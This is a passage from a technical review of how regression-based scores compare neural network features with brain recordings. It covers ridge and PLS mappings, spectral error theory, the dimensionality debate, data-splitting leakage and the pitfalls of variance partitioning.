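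Many researchers also standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training data alone, as they do in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), which compares models with fMRI recordings. Standardising changes the variance along each direction in the feature space, and penalised regression is sensitive to that variance, so two studies of the same layer can get different scores if only one of them standardised.

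### Reducing the number of features

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in the activations and orders them by how much the activations vary along each. Keeping only the leading components leaves the regression with far fewer predictors. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, kept 1,000 components per layer, purely to save memory and time. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) uses only 100 in its regressions on language-model features.

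The directions with the most variance may not be the ones that predict brain activity. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used reduced-rank regression to measure how far these two sets of directions differ. They first fitted an ordinary ridge regression from a language model's activations to all the recording sites. They then found the few patterns across sites that made up most of the predicted activity, and kept only the directions in the activations that produced those patterns. They refitted the regression on these directions alone and scored it on held-out data.

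Across three datasets of people listening to stories or watching a film, 1–3% of the original number of dimensions was enough to recover the full score. On the podcast recordings, the average was 20 dimensions. PCA generally needed hundreds to do as well, so keeping only the first 100 principal components can discard signal that the layer contains. When this happens, the score keeps rising as the researcher adds components, so plotting the score against the number of components can reveal the problem.

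The components PCA finds also depend on the stimuli used to compute them. For language, Paris and Finn found that components computed from one dataset's stimuli predicted responses in a second dataset less well than components computed from the second dataset's own stimuli. Elmoznino and Bonner computed their components from ImageNet photographs and applied them to the images the monkeys saw, which showed objects pasted on scenes. They got similar results with pooling in place of PCA, which suggests that the mismatch did not drive their findings.

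### Setting the ridge penalty

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on their squared size:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\; \lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

A small $\alpha$ lets the weights fit noise in the training responses, while a large one shrinks the predictions towards the mean. In nested cross-validation, the researcher chooses $\alpha$ by testing each candidate value on inner splits of the training data, then refits with the best one on all the training data and scores that fit once on the test data. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) describes such a procedure, with seven candidates from 1 to 1,000,000 and whole stories held out.

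If the researcher picks $\alpha$ by its test score, the reported score is too high. If the range of candidates is too narrow, the score is too low, and the best value will keep falling at the edge of the range. If the inner parts are easier to predict than the real test set, for instance because shuffling put neighbouring moments of a story in different parts, the chosen penalty will tend to be too weak.

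The best penalty also differs between recording units, since a noisy voxel needs more shrinkage than a reliable one. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* uses a single $\alpha$ for 1,000 patches of cortex. This saves computation, but some differences in score between patches may reflect how well the shared penalty suits each one.

When a regression combines several sets of features, such as a handful of acoustic measures and thousands of language-model activations, one penalty cannot suit them all. Banded ridge regression therefore gives each set its own penalty, as *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) explains. With a single set of features, it reduces to ordinary ridge regression.

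### Partial least squares in Brain-Score

Brain-Score's standard pipeline has long used partial least squares (PLS) instead of a ridge penalty. PLS finds the direction in the features and the direction across the recording sites that vary together most strongly, then finds further such pairs one at a time. It regresses the responses on the feature directions, called components, of which Brain-Score keeps 25. Keeping all of them would be equivalent to least squares with no penalty, so the number of components controls regularization, as $\alpha$ does in ridge.

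Elmoznino and Bonner describe the rest of the procedure, which uses ten-fold cross-validation. For each site, the software correlates predicted and recorded responses on the held-out images and averages the correlations over the ten folds. It then divides the median across sites by the median noise ceiling and squares the result. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) applies the same 25-component regression to about 100 neurons in each of V1 and V2.

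Every network gets the same 25 components, however its activations are organised. A network that spreads the relevant signal over more directions loses some of it, so its score changes with the number of components. Switching between PLS and ridge seems to matter less. Canatar and colleagues found that the two methods' scores correlated strongly in all four visual areas when they used the same squared correlation for both. The agreement was only moderate when they compared Brain-Score's squared correlation with the size of the ridge errors, partly because a correlation ignores the scale of the predictions.

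### Delays

To account for the slow blood response, fMRI studies add delayed copies of every feature, which makes the regression much larger. With delays of one to four scans, as Cheng and colleagues used, a layer with 1,600 features needs 6,400 weights for each voxel. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses five delays at once.

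*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* avoids the extra weights by pairing every patch of cortex with the features from two scans earlier. A patch whose blood response peaks sooner or later than that gets a low score even if the model describes its activity well. The map of scores then partly reflects differences in the timing of blood flow. Refitting with several delays would reveal this, because scores would rise more in the mistimed patches than elsewhere.

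### Choosing the layer

Most studies report the layer that best predicts the data. The final layer is often a poor default. In the six language models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the layer that best predicted the brain was 40–70% of the way through the network. But choosing a layer by its score on the test data is a form of fitting, because the highest score is partly due to chance.

Suppose all the layers of a network predict a brain area equally well, and sampling error gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the best of 10 layers will score about 0.015 too high on average, and the best of 50 about 0.022 too high. Errors in real layers are correlated, which reduces the bias, but it still favours networks with more layers. Choosing the layer on some of the data and scoring only that layer on the rest avoids this bias.

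The same applies to any other setting chosen by score. For their ECoG data, Cheng and colleagues fitted a separate regression at each of 128 time lags, from two seconds before each word to two seconds after it, and used the score at the best lag as the model's score. That score is partly due to luck unless the lag is chosen using other data.

### Why equal information can get unequal scores

Even a regression with none of these faults does not simply measure how much information the features contain. Take one direction in a network's feature space, and let $x$ be the activations along it for a fixed set of stimuli. Its eigenvalue is $\lambda=\sum x^2$, which is large if the activations vary a lot along that direction. A neuron responds as $y=\beta x$, with no noise. Ridge regression then gives

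$$\hat w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+\alpha}=\beta\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha}$$

so it keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ of the signal. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) uses the same factor for every direction of a full regression. The part of the variance left unexplained is $\big(\alpha/(\lambda+\alpha)\big)^2$.

Suppose two networks both fully represent the neuron's preferred property, one along a direction with $\lambda=9$ and the other along a direction with $\lambda=1$. With $\alpha=1$, ridge keeps 90% of the signal from the first network and leaves 1% of the variance unexplained. It keeps half of the signal from the second and leaves 25% unexplained.

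Multiplying the weaker network's activations by three would raise its eigenvalue from 1 to 9 and remove the gap. A linear map can undo this rescaling, so the two networks are equivalent under the class of linear maps. But the ridge penalty makes the score depend on scale, which the researcher meant to ignore. Rotating the features does not change the score, because it does not change the squared size of the weights. Ridge regression therefore distinguishes between networks somewhat as the stricter class of rotations would.

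Shrinking a prediction doesn't change its correlation with the data, so using a correlation as the score hides the problem when only one direction matters. When several matter, they can shrink by different amounts, which lowers the correlation. For example, if a neuron responds equally to two unrelated properties, one with $\lambda=9$ and one with $\lambda=1$, the prediction contains 90% of the first and 50% of the second. $R^2$ is then 87% and $r^2$ about 92%, though the network represents both properties perfectly.

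Lowering $\alpha$ would fix this example because the example has no noise. In real recordings, the same $\alpha$ applies to every direction, so lowering it to fit one direction better also makes the mapping fit more noise along the others.

### The spectral theory

Canatar and colleagues extended this reasoning to a whole regression, using an earlier theory of how well such models generalise. They measure the error as the squared difference between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the total squared response. Let $X$ hold a network's activations for $P$ stimuli and $Y$ the neural responses. The first step breaks the activations into patterns across the stimuli:

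$$XX^\top=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\lambda_i v_iv_i^\top,\qquad W_i=\frac{\lVert Y^\top v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern across the stimuli, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the network's activations vary in that pattern. The alignment term $W_i$ is the share of the neural responses that follows the same pattern. The eigenvalues depend only on the network and the stimuli, while the alignment terms also depend on the brain. After training on $p$ stimuli, the expected error is

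$$E_g(p)=\sum_i W_i\,E_i(p),\qquad E_i(p)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{p\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2$$

$$\kappa=\alpha+\kappa\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{p\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad \gamma=\sum_i\frac{p\lambda_i^2}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

The bracket has the same form as the unexplained fraction in the one-direction example, with $p\lambda_i$ in place of $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ in place of $\alpha$, so $\kappa$ acts as an effective penalty. It stays above zero even when $\alpha$ is zero, provided the network varies along more directions than there are training stimuli. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every direction and arises because the training stimuli are only a sample.

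The formula gives a sensible answer in the extreme case where all $P$ eigenvalues equal $\lambda$ and $\alpha=0$. Then $\kappa=\lambda(P-p)$, $\gamma=p/P$, and the error is $1-p/P$, so training on 60% of the stimuli leaves an error of 40%. Equal eigenvalues mean that the network's responses to any two stimuli have nothing in common, so the regression fits the responses to the training stimuli exactly and predicts nothing for the others. The error in this theory covers all the stimuli, including those used for fitting. With a tiny penalty and a 60/40 split, the error on new stimuli alone is about two and a half times as large.

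A network generally scores well when most of the neural response lies along patterns with large eigenvalues. It can score badly either because its activations vary little along the patterns in the neural response or because they don't contain those patterns at all.

#### Different errors of the same size

Two networks with the same total error can make it in different ways. Canatar and colleagues write $\widetilde W_i=W_iE_i(p)$ for the error along pattern $i$ and summarise these errors with a radius and a dimension:

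$$R_{em}=\sqrt{\sum_i \widetilde W_i^2},\qquad D_{em}=\frac{\big(\sum_i \widetilde W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \widetilde W_i^2},\qquad E_g=R_{em}\sqrt{D_{em}}$$

If a network's error of 0.4 lies along a single pattern, the radius $R_{em}$ is 0.4 and the dimension $D_{em}$ is 1. If the same error is spread evenly over four patterns, the radius is 0.2 and the dimension is 4. The product $R_{em}\sqrt{D_{em}}$ is 0.4 in both cases, so an ordinary score would not distinguish the two cases.

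The team tested the formula on 516 stages of 32 vision networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and networks with recurrent connections. The recordings were V1 and V2 responses to 135 textures, and V4 and IT responses to 3,200 object images. The team trained the mapping on 60% of the stimuli with almost no penalty ($10^{-14}$). The predicted errors matched the measured ones closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.9 in V1 and V2.

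Networks with similar errors differed in radius and dimension. For example, networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes, predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as ordinary networks, but their errors fell on fewer patterns. However, at each level of error, existing vision networks covered a fairly narrow range of combinations of radius and dimension. The theory allows a wider range, and Canatar and colleagues had expected one.

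#### Eigenvalues or alignment

The formula also lets researchers combine the eigenvalues of one network with the alignment terms of another, which they couldn't do in a real network. Canatar and colleagues did this with a trained and an untrained copy of ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. The two copies had very different eigenvalues, but the trained network's alignment terms produced lower error in IT with either set of eigenvalues. Training therefore improved predictions mainly by bringing the network's patterns closer to the brain's.

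The same method gave a different result for V1 when it was used to compare early and late stages of each network. Early stages predicted V1 better, mostly because of their eigenvalues. In IT, late stages did better because of the alignment terms. An advantage in V1 may therefore be weaker evidence of shared patterns than an equal advantage in IT.

The eigenvalues also depend on the stimuli. In the network that the team examined in detail, they fell off more slowly in early stages for the textures used for V1 and V2, but in late stages for the object images used for V4 and IT. The recorded neurons cannot explain this reversal, because the eigenvalues don't depend on them. Part of the apparent match between early layers and early visual areas could therefore come from the choice of images.

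#### Training set size

Rankings can also change with the amount of training data. Suppose network A strongly represents 90% of the variance in a neuron's response and none of the rest, while network B weakly represents all of it. Let the variance per stimulus along the relevant direction be 1 in A and 0.1 in B, with $\alpha=1$ and no noise. With 10 training stimuli, A leaves about 11% of the variance unexplained and B leaves 25%. With 100, A still leaves 10%, but B leaves less than 1%. Canatar and colleagues saw such a reversal in a smaller network, ResNet18, where one late stage had the lowest error in IT among the plotted stages when training data were scarce and the highest when they were plentiful. It therefore helps to report scores at several training sizes.

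The theory is limited by its assumption that the same stimulus always produces the same response, and it becomes less accurate as the share of data used for training grows. The texture data included only 135 stimuli. The main experiments also used the same tiny penalty throughout, whereas most studies tune it, and Canatar and colleagues leave the tuned case to future work.

A high score can also hide large errors in the weights on low-variance directions. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why networks that predict neurons well often fail when researchers use them to design images that should drive those neurons. If natural images barely vary along some direction, a large error in the weight on that direction hardly affects predictions for natural images. But designing an image means changing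 it in the direction of the weights, so the error has its full effect. The explanation relies on a simplified linear model, but it gives a concrete reason not to treat a high score as evidence that the fitted weights are right.

### Does the score reward high-dimensional networks?

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) draw a much harsher conclusion from this kind of mathematics in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*. They argue that the field never agreed on what makes a model of the brain good, adopted neural predictivity as a stand-in, and then overfitted to it. They think researchers searching for high-scoring networks have mostly rediscovered which features suit linear regression. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Another version of the paper, *Does Maximizing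 Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, is milder and calls for a more pluralistic approach.

In their opening example, the most predictive models disagreed with key properties of the neural circuit. The example concerns grid cells, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues concluded that networks trained to track their position from their own movements predicted recordings from this area up to the noise ceiling. But Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argue in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that this training produces units that fire like grid cells only when researchers induce them through other design choices. They suggest the networks may have scored well simply because they gave the regression a richer, higher-dimensional set of functions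 to combine. Supporters of the original account have published a defence, so the example is contested.

The main evidence about dimensionality comes from Elmoznino and Bonner, who measured each layer's effective dimensionality, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$. This is about the number of directions that carry most of the variance. Three equal eigenvalues give 3, and eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. Across 568 convolutional layers from 46 networks, layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted macaque IT better. The relationship also held within each group of untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks, and when networks were compared at the same layer. It held for human fMRI and for RSA, which fits no weights, but not for macaque V1.

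Elmoznino and Bonner's simulations suggest that a network with few dimensions predicts the brain only if it happens to have the right ones, while a network with many is likely to include some of them. They point out that high-dimensional networks should therefore tend to score better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. However, the high-dimensional layers were also better at learning to sort images into 50 new categories, so their dimensions did more than give a regression more predictors.

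Canatar and colleagues found no strong relationship between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any of their four brain areas. When they averaged each filter's output over the image, as Elmoznino and Bonner had done, the relationship appeared in IT. They concluded that pooling discards variation that matters for prediction. Elmoznino and Bonner had pooled to isolate the variety of features a network has learned, and they still found a relationship without pooling, though a weaker one. They also warn against comparing effective dimensionality across different architectures, as Canatar and colleagues did with their 32 networks. The two results are compatible if higher dimensionality goes with better prediction among similar convolutional networks but is only weakly related to it across networks in general.

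*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* makes the fullest reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. Scores have levelled off or fallen in several areas, whereas they should have kept rising if researchers had overfitted to neural predictivity. The largest gains came from real advances in AI, such as networks trained to categorise images. Measures that fit no weights usually agree with regression about which kinds of network do best. Effective dimensionality fails to predict scores in rodent entorhinal cortex, human auditory cortex and several vision datasets. One counterexample, a simple recurrent network with high predictivity and low dimensionality, comes from an earlier paper by Schaeffer's own group.

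These replies count against the claim that dimensionality explains most scores, but they do less to show that the scores identify brain-like networks. We would also expect flat scores if a biased measure had reached its limit. The score can also be raised deliberately. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* raises one network's IT score above that of every trained model it compares, without changing the network's outputs. Cloos, Cueva and colleagues (2024) optimised synthetic data to resemble recordings from five experiments on monkeys, and found that such data could score highly on linear regression without encoding the variables the animals' tasks depended on. Canatar and colleagues' finding that training mainly improved alignment is better evidence against the strongest form of the critique. If scores reflected only the biases of regression,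 swapping the eigenvalues should have mattered more.

Work on language models has since found a similar pattern with a different measure, intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a possibly curved set of activations. Across the layers of their language models, Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.88 with fMRI scores and 0.83 with ECoG scores. For speech models, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.29. Cheng and colleagues interpret high intrinsic dimension as a sign that a layer represents abstract meaning, not as a cause of high scores in its own right. Linear measures of dimension, which are closer to what a ridge regression depends on, gave weaker results. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reports that in two language models, predictivity peaked just after the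 last high-dimensional phase.

Paris and Finn's result makes it less likely that size alone helps the regression. In their data, a few dozen well-chosen directions did as well as thousands, and often better than the full ridge fit, so most of the extra dimensions didn't help and often made the fit worse. The result leaves open whether larger representations are more likely to contain the useful directions.

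The most direct test is to change a network's dimensionality and see whether the score changes. Kostousov and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that concentrates activity into fewer dimensions. How well the networks predicted IT varied comparatively little with how steeply the eigenvalues fell off. The loss in predictivity depended more on the strength of the penalty, which suggests that interference with training caused much of it. They tested only one layer of one type of network, and the penalty changed more than dimensionality. Cheng and colleagues instead trained models directly to predict brain activity and found that intrinsic dimension rose. That result fits their account of shared meaning but does not show that raising a network's dimension would raise its score.

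## Splitting the data and ruling out simpler explanations

A carefully fitted regression can still score well for the wrong reason if the held-out data are too similar to the training data. This happens easily with brain recordings because they are autocorrelated, meaning that samples taken close together in time tend to be alike. The blood response to one sentence is still fading when the next begins, and slower changes such as scanner drift carry over for longer. Language is autocorrelated too, since neighbouring sentences usually share a topic. A language model that reads each sentence along with the preceding text will therefore represent neighbours similarly.

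A shuffled split assigns samples to the training and test sets at random, so a held-out sentence usually has neighbours in the training set. A contiguous split holds out whole passages, runs or stories. Suppose a voxel's response drifts at random, with a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive samples and no relation to the stimulus. If the samples on either side of a held-out one are in the training set, adding them with a weight of 0.4 each explains 40% of the variance in the held-out sample. If all the nearby samples are held out too, the training samples explain almost none of that variance.

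The neighbours' responses can affect the prediction even though the regression doesn't receive them as inputs. If a network's features are similar for sentences 1, 2 and 3, weights that reproduce the responses to sentences 1 and 3 will predict a response to sentence 2 somewhere in between.

### A baseline that knows only which samples are neighbours

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) first showed how badly this affects some influential results on language models. Hadidi and colleagues then extended the analysis to 45 models. Both studies used the three datasets behind Schrimpf and colleagues' findings.

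| Dataset | People and method | Material | Samples | Recording units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (Pereira2018) | 10, fMRI | 168 short passages, read one sentence at a time | 627 sentences | 13,553 voxels |
| Sentences (Fedorenko2016) | 5, ECoG | 52 eight-word sentences, read word by word | 416 words | 97 electrodes |
| Stories (Blank2014) | 5, fMRI | 8 stories, heard | 1,317 scans, 2 seconds apart | 60 brain regions |

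Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits. To measure how much a model could gain from shuffled splits alone, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no access to the text, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). It starts with a table that has one row and one column per sample, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. It then blurs the values across neighbouring samples, but only within the same passage, sentence or story. For example, the second sentence of a passage might end up with 0.6 in its own column and 0.2 in each of the columns for the first and third sentences.

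If only that second sentence is held out, the regression can fit the first and third, and the overlap in their columns produces a prediction for the second. If the whole passage is held out, its columns contain only zeros in the training data, so the regression gives them no weight and predicts the same value for every sentence in the passage. OASM therefore scores zero under a contiguous split.

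Under shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain responses about as well as, or better than, GPT-2 XL, the best-scoring model in Schrimpf and colleagues' study. GPT-2 XL was not significantly better on any dataset. This held for three ways of combining the activations of the words in a sentence, and with or without a ridge penalty. GPT-2 XL could use the best of its 48 layers, so to keep the comparison fair, OASM could use the best of 48 degrees of blurring.

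Under contiguous splits, OASM's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above OASM's, so the model predicts something about responses to new passages, although much less than it appeared to under shuffled splits.

Hadidi and colleagues accept that some of the leaked signal behind OASM's success is probably linguistic, because sentences in the same passage have related meanings. But they argue that a shuffled split cannot separate this signal from drift, and that we learn nothing about how the brain processes language from a model with no linguistic content.

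### What changes under a contiguous split

Shuffling raises scores by different amounts for different layers and models, so it can distort comparisons between models. For the passages, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored highest under shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest under contiguous ones. The correlation between the two layer profiles ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the word activations were combined. For the stories, the profile also reversed under two of the three ways of combining them. The ECoG profiles were fairly similar under both splits, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.61, so shuffling distorted them less than the fMRI profiles.

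Three of Schrimpf and colleagues' main comparisons did not hold up. They had found that GPT-style models, which read only from left to right, predicted the brain better than bidirectional models, which also use the words that follow. Under contiguous splits, and with activations combined in the way that worked best for each model, the left-to-right models had no consistent advantage on any dataset.

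That advantage also depended on how the activations were extracted. Schrimpf and colleagues had represented each sentence by the activations at its last token. With this method, left-to-right models were significantly better than bidirectional ones in 51.1% of comparisons on the passages, even under contiguous splits. When activations were averaged or summed over the sentence instead, the figure was below 10%.

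Schrimpf and colleagues had also reported that models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. Among models that use context, this agreement mostly disappeared. When every model used the same extraction method, only one of nine comparisons between pairs of datasets was significant.

The best-known finding was that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues reused the original next-word scores and found no significant correlation among models that use context when each model used its best extraction method. The correlation returned when they included two static word-vector models, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Both do poorly on both tasks, so including them was enough to create a trend.

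Static word vectors scored lower than every model that uses context, and this result did replicate across all three datasets. The gap could mean that the brain responses depend on context, but it could also come from much simpler information available to models with context, such as how far into a passage a sentence comes.

### Dividing the score between a model and simpler features

Predictors that could explain a score without the model are called nuisance features. The usual way to measure their contribution is variance partitioning, which fits three regressions: one on the model features, one on the nuisance features, and one on both together. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* gives the formulas for any two feature sets $A$ and $B$:

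$$R^2_{\text{unique}(A)}=R^2_{A,B}-R^2_B,\qquad R^2_{\text{shared}}=R^2_A+R^2_B-R^2_{A,B}$$

Suppose the model features explain 0.20 of the variance in held-out responses, the nuisance features explain 0.15, and both together explain 0.22. The model features then explain 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07 that the nuisance features don't, and the nuisance features explain 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02 that the model features don't. The remaining 0.13 is shared, so the nuisance features account for 65% of the model's score (0.13 / 0.20).

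Hadidi and colleagues applied this calculation to OASM and GPT-2 XL under shuffled splits. OASM accounted for over 80% of GPT-2 XL's score on the passages, over 50% on the sentences and nearly all of it on the stories.

#### Banded ridge regression

For the passages, Hadidi and colleagues described each sentence's position and length with five columns, while a layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600. A single ridge penalty strong enough to stop 1,600 weights from fitting noise may shrink the five useful ones almost to nothing, so the team used banded ridge regression for the joint fit:

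$$\min_{w_A,w_B}\;\lVert y-X_Aw_A-X_Bw_B\rVert^2+\alpha_A\lVert w_A\rVert^2+\alpha_B\lVert w_B\rVert^2$$

If a feature set doesn't help prediction, its best penalty becomes very large and the set drops out. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from people watching films. Features describing the objects and actions on screen predicted activity in early visual areas when used alone, because certain objects and actions tend to go with certain kinds of motion. In a joint banded regression with motion features, the object and action features dropped out in those areas but still contributed in higher ones.

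#### What position and word rate explain

Hadidi and colleagues used this method to test a set of nuisance features they call PWR, for position and word rate. For the passages, PWR consists of each sentence's position in the passage and its word count. For the stories, it combines the number of words in each two-second chunk with a signal that rises at the beginning of the story and then stays flat. For the isolated sentences, which all have eight words, it includes only the position of each word.

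Under contiguous splits, PWR did as well as static word vectors on the passages, about as well as the language models on the sentences, and better than them on the stories. PWR and GloVe, a standard set of static word vectors, together accounted for over 85% of GPT-2 XL's score on the passages. PWR alone accounted for over 80% on the sentences and nearly 100% on the stories. Adding GPT-2 XL to these baselines significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes, and in none of the story regions. Three other language models gave similar results.

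Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained language models, whose weights are still random, predict brain data surprisingly well, and took this as a sign that the architecture itself produces brain-like computations. But PWR accounted for more than 98% of the untrained GPT-2 XL's score on each dataset, and adding the network to PWR did not significantly improve the prediction for any recording unit.

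Feghhi and colleagues explain how a random network can carry information about a sentence's position and length. GPT-2 adds a different vector to its input at each position in the text. Even when these vectors are random, they are the same for every passage, so sentences in the same position end up with similar activations. A nonlinear step in the network also turns values that average zero into values with a positive average, so longer sentences get larger totals when the activations are added up over a sentence.

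### How far the criticism reaches

Nastase, a neuroscientist who mostly uses long, natural stories, agreed with the objection to shuffled splits but warned against extending it to the whole field. *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), written about an earlier version of the paper, lists several laboratories that already used contiguous splits or entirely separate test stories. Many also included word rate as a nuisance feature. The published paper supports this warning. Of the 28 studies of other datasets that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed, only one used shuffled splits. The problem was concentrated in eight studies, seven of which did not clearly report how they split their data.

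Nastase also argued that the three datasets are small and unusual. They have 10, 5 and 5 participants, and two of them use isolated sentences or short passages, which may reveal little about what a language model's use of context adds. The link between next-word prediction and neural predictivity has held up in larger datasets. One study found it in fMRI recordings from 100 people and in magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from 95 people. Another found it in people who each listened to five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues now describe the wider evidence as mixed but leaning positive. One of the studies they cite found the link only within families of models, and another found that a model's neural predictivity can stop tracking its next-word prediction later in training.

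Nastase also objected to the choice of voxels. Schrimpf and colleagues had kept those that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. These voxels may respond strongly to every sentence, but an encoding model can only predict differences between sentences. Hadidi and colleagues reply that responses in these regions vary reliably from sentence to sentence. They accept, however, that other regions may have voxels with a richer signal, that position and word rate may have an unusual advantage in the regions they tested, and that noise and small samples may have disadvantaged the larger models.

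The re-analysis therefore shows that these three datasets can't support the original conclusions, but not whether better data could. Larger datasets can also be affected by nuisance features. An earlier study by another group found signals related to position in the first 100 seconds of stories and excluded that period from its tests.

Researchers have begun to change how they split their data. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses Brain-Score's language benchmarks, keeps whole passages, stories or sentences together and splits at random only for a newer dataset of 1,000 separate six-word sentences.

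Grouping samples into contiguous blocks still leaves some leakage at the edges, because the blood response to the end of one block overlaps with the start of the next. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for encoding models, reports much higher scores for shuffled splits than for contiguous ones, and the lowest scores for contiguous splits with the samples next to each boundary removed.

Shuffling does have the advantage that the training set covers a wider range of topics. Hadidi and colleagues got the same benefit without shuffling. The passage dataset has three or four passages on each topic, and they held out at most one per topic at a time, so the training set always contained others on the same topic. Nastase suggests even stricter tests, such as restarting the language model's context at each boundary so that the features of a test passage contain nothing from the training text.

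### When the partition misleads

Variance partitioning assumes that adding features never makes a prediction worse. This is true on the data used for fitting, but on held-out data extra features can cause overfitting and lower the score. Suppose the joint regression in the earlier example scores 0.18 instead of 0.22. The model's unique share falls to 0.03, the nuisance features get an impossible unique share of −0.02, and they seem to account for 85% of the model's score. Hadidi and colleagues correct for this by using the model's own score whenever the joint one is lower. Here that raises the joint score to 0.20 and lowers the 85% to 75%.

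Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, propose fitting a separate regression for each feature set and then mixing the predictions:

$$\hat y=a\,\hat y_A+(1-a)\,\hat y_B,\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

The mixing weight $a$ comes from predictions for parts of the training data left out of the first fit. Suppose each regression leaves 80% of the variance unexplained, but their errors overlap only partly, with a covariance equal to 60% of the variance. An equal mix then leaves 70% unexplained. In tests on a large fMRI dataset, the mixed model did at least as well as the best single feature set, while one regression on all the features often did worse.

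Suppression causes the opposite error by making a model's unique share too large. Suppose a neuron responds to a property $s$, and the model has one feature, $s+n$, where $n$ is an unrelated nuisance property with the same variance as $s$. The model feature alone explains 50% of the neuron's variance, and $n$ alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, because the regression can subtract $n$ from the model's feature. The model's unique share is then 100%, twice what it explains alone, and the shared variance is −50%. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), which compares vision networks with human fMRI data, reports that its estimates of what rival networks add are probably too high for this reason. Mixing separate predictions can't produce this gain, because $n$ predicts nothing by itself.

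A poorly measured nuisance feature also inflates the model's unique share of explained variance. Suppose a voxel responds only to a confound $c$, and the nuisance feature and the model each equal $c$ plus independent noise with the same variance as $c$. Each explains 50% of the voxel's response alone, and together they explain 67%. The model's unique share is therefore 17%, although the confound is the only relevant thing it contains. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that such false positives become more common as samples grow, because a larger sample makes the leftover share easier to detect. In some of its simulations the error rate approached 100%. A count of words per scan is likely to be an imperfect measure of whatever makes the brain signal follow word rate, so a small but highly significant unique share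 is weak evidence that the model explains anything beyond word rate.

Many studies replace negative $R^2$ values with zero before averaging, which inflates the average. If two voxels with a true score of zero come out at 0.10 and −0.10, their average rises from 0 to 0.05. Hadidi and colleagues limit this distortion by averaging over each person's recording units first. Their percentages can still be unstable when the model's score is close to zero, as it was on the stories. If the model and the nuisance features each explain 0.010, a joint score of 0.012 means the nuisance features account for 80% of the model's score, while a joint score of 0.010 means they account for 100%.

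With many feature sets, the partition becomes unmanageable. Dupré la Tour and colleagues analysed 22, which would need over four million regressions to cover every combination. They instead give each set a share of the joint score, based on its own part $\hat y_j$ of the joint prediction $\hat y$:

$$\tilde R^2_j=\frac{\sum_t \hat y_{j,t}\,(2y_t-\hat y_t)}{\sum_t y_t^2}$$

where $y_t$ is the response at time $t$, measured from its mean. The shares always add up to the joint $R^2$, but they can be hard to interpret. In one of their examples, a neuron responds as $v$, and two features equal $u-v$ and $-u+2v$, where $u$ and $v$ are unrelated. Adding the features together predicts the neuron perfectly, but the first gets a share of −100% and the second 200%. If two feature sets are identical, the split between them can depend on nothing more than where the search for the penalties began.

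Even a sound partition of the variance leaves the shared part ambiguous. In the sentence dataset, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, which the original researchers took as a sign that the reader is building up the meaning of the sentence. A position feature captures that rise, but so would a model that builds up meaning, and Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the two the brain responses reflect. Their 80% is the share that a simpler explanation could account for, and the share it does account for may be smaller.

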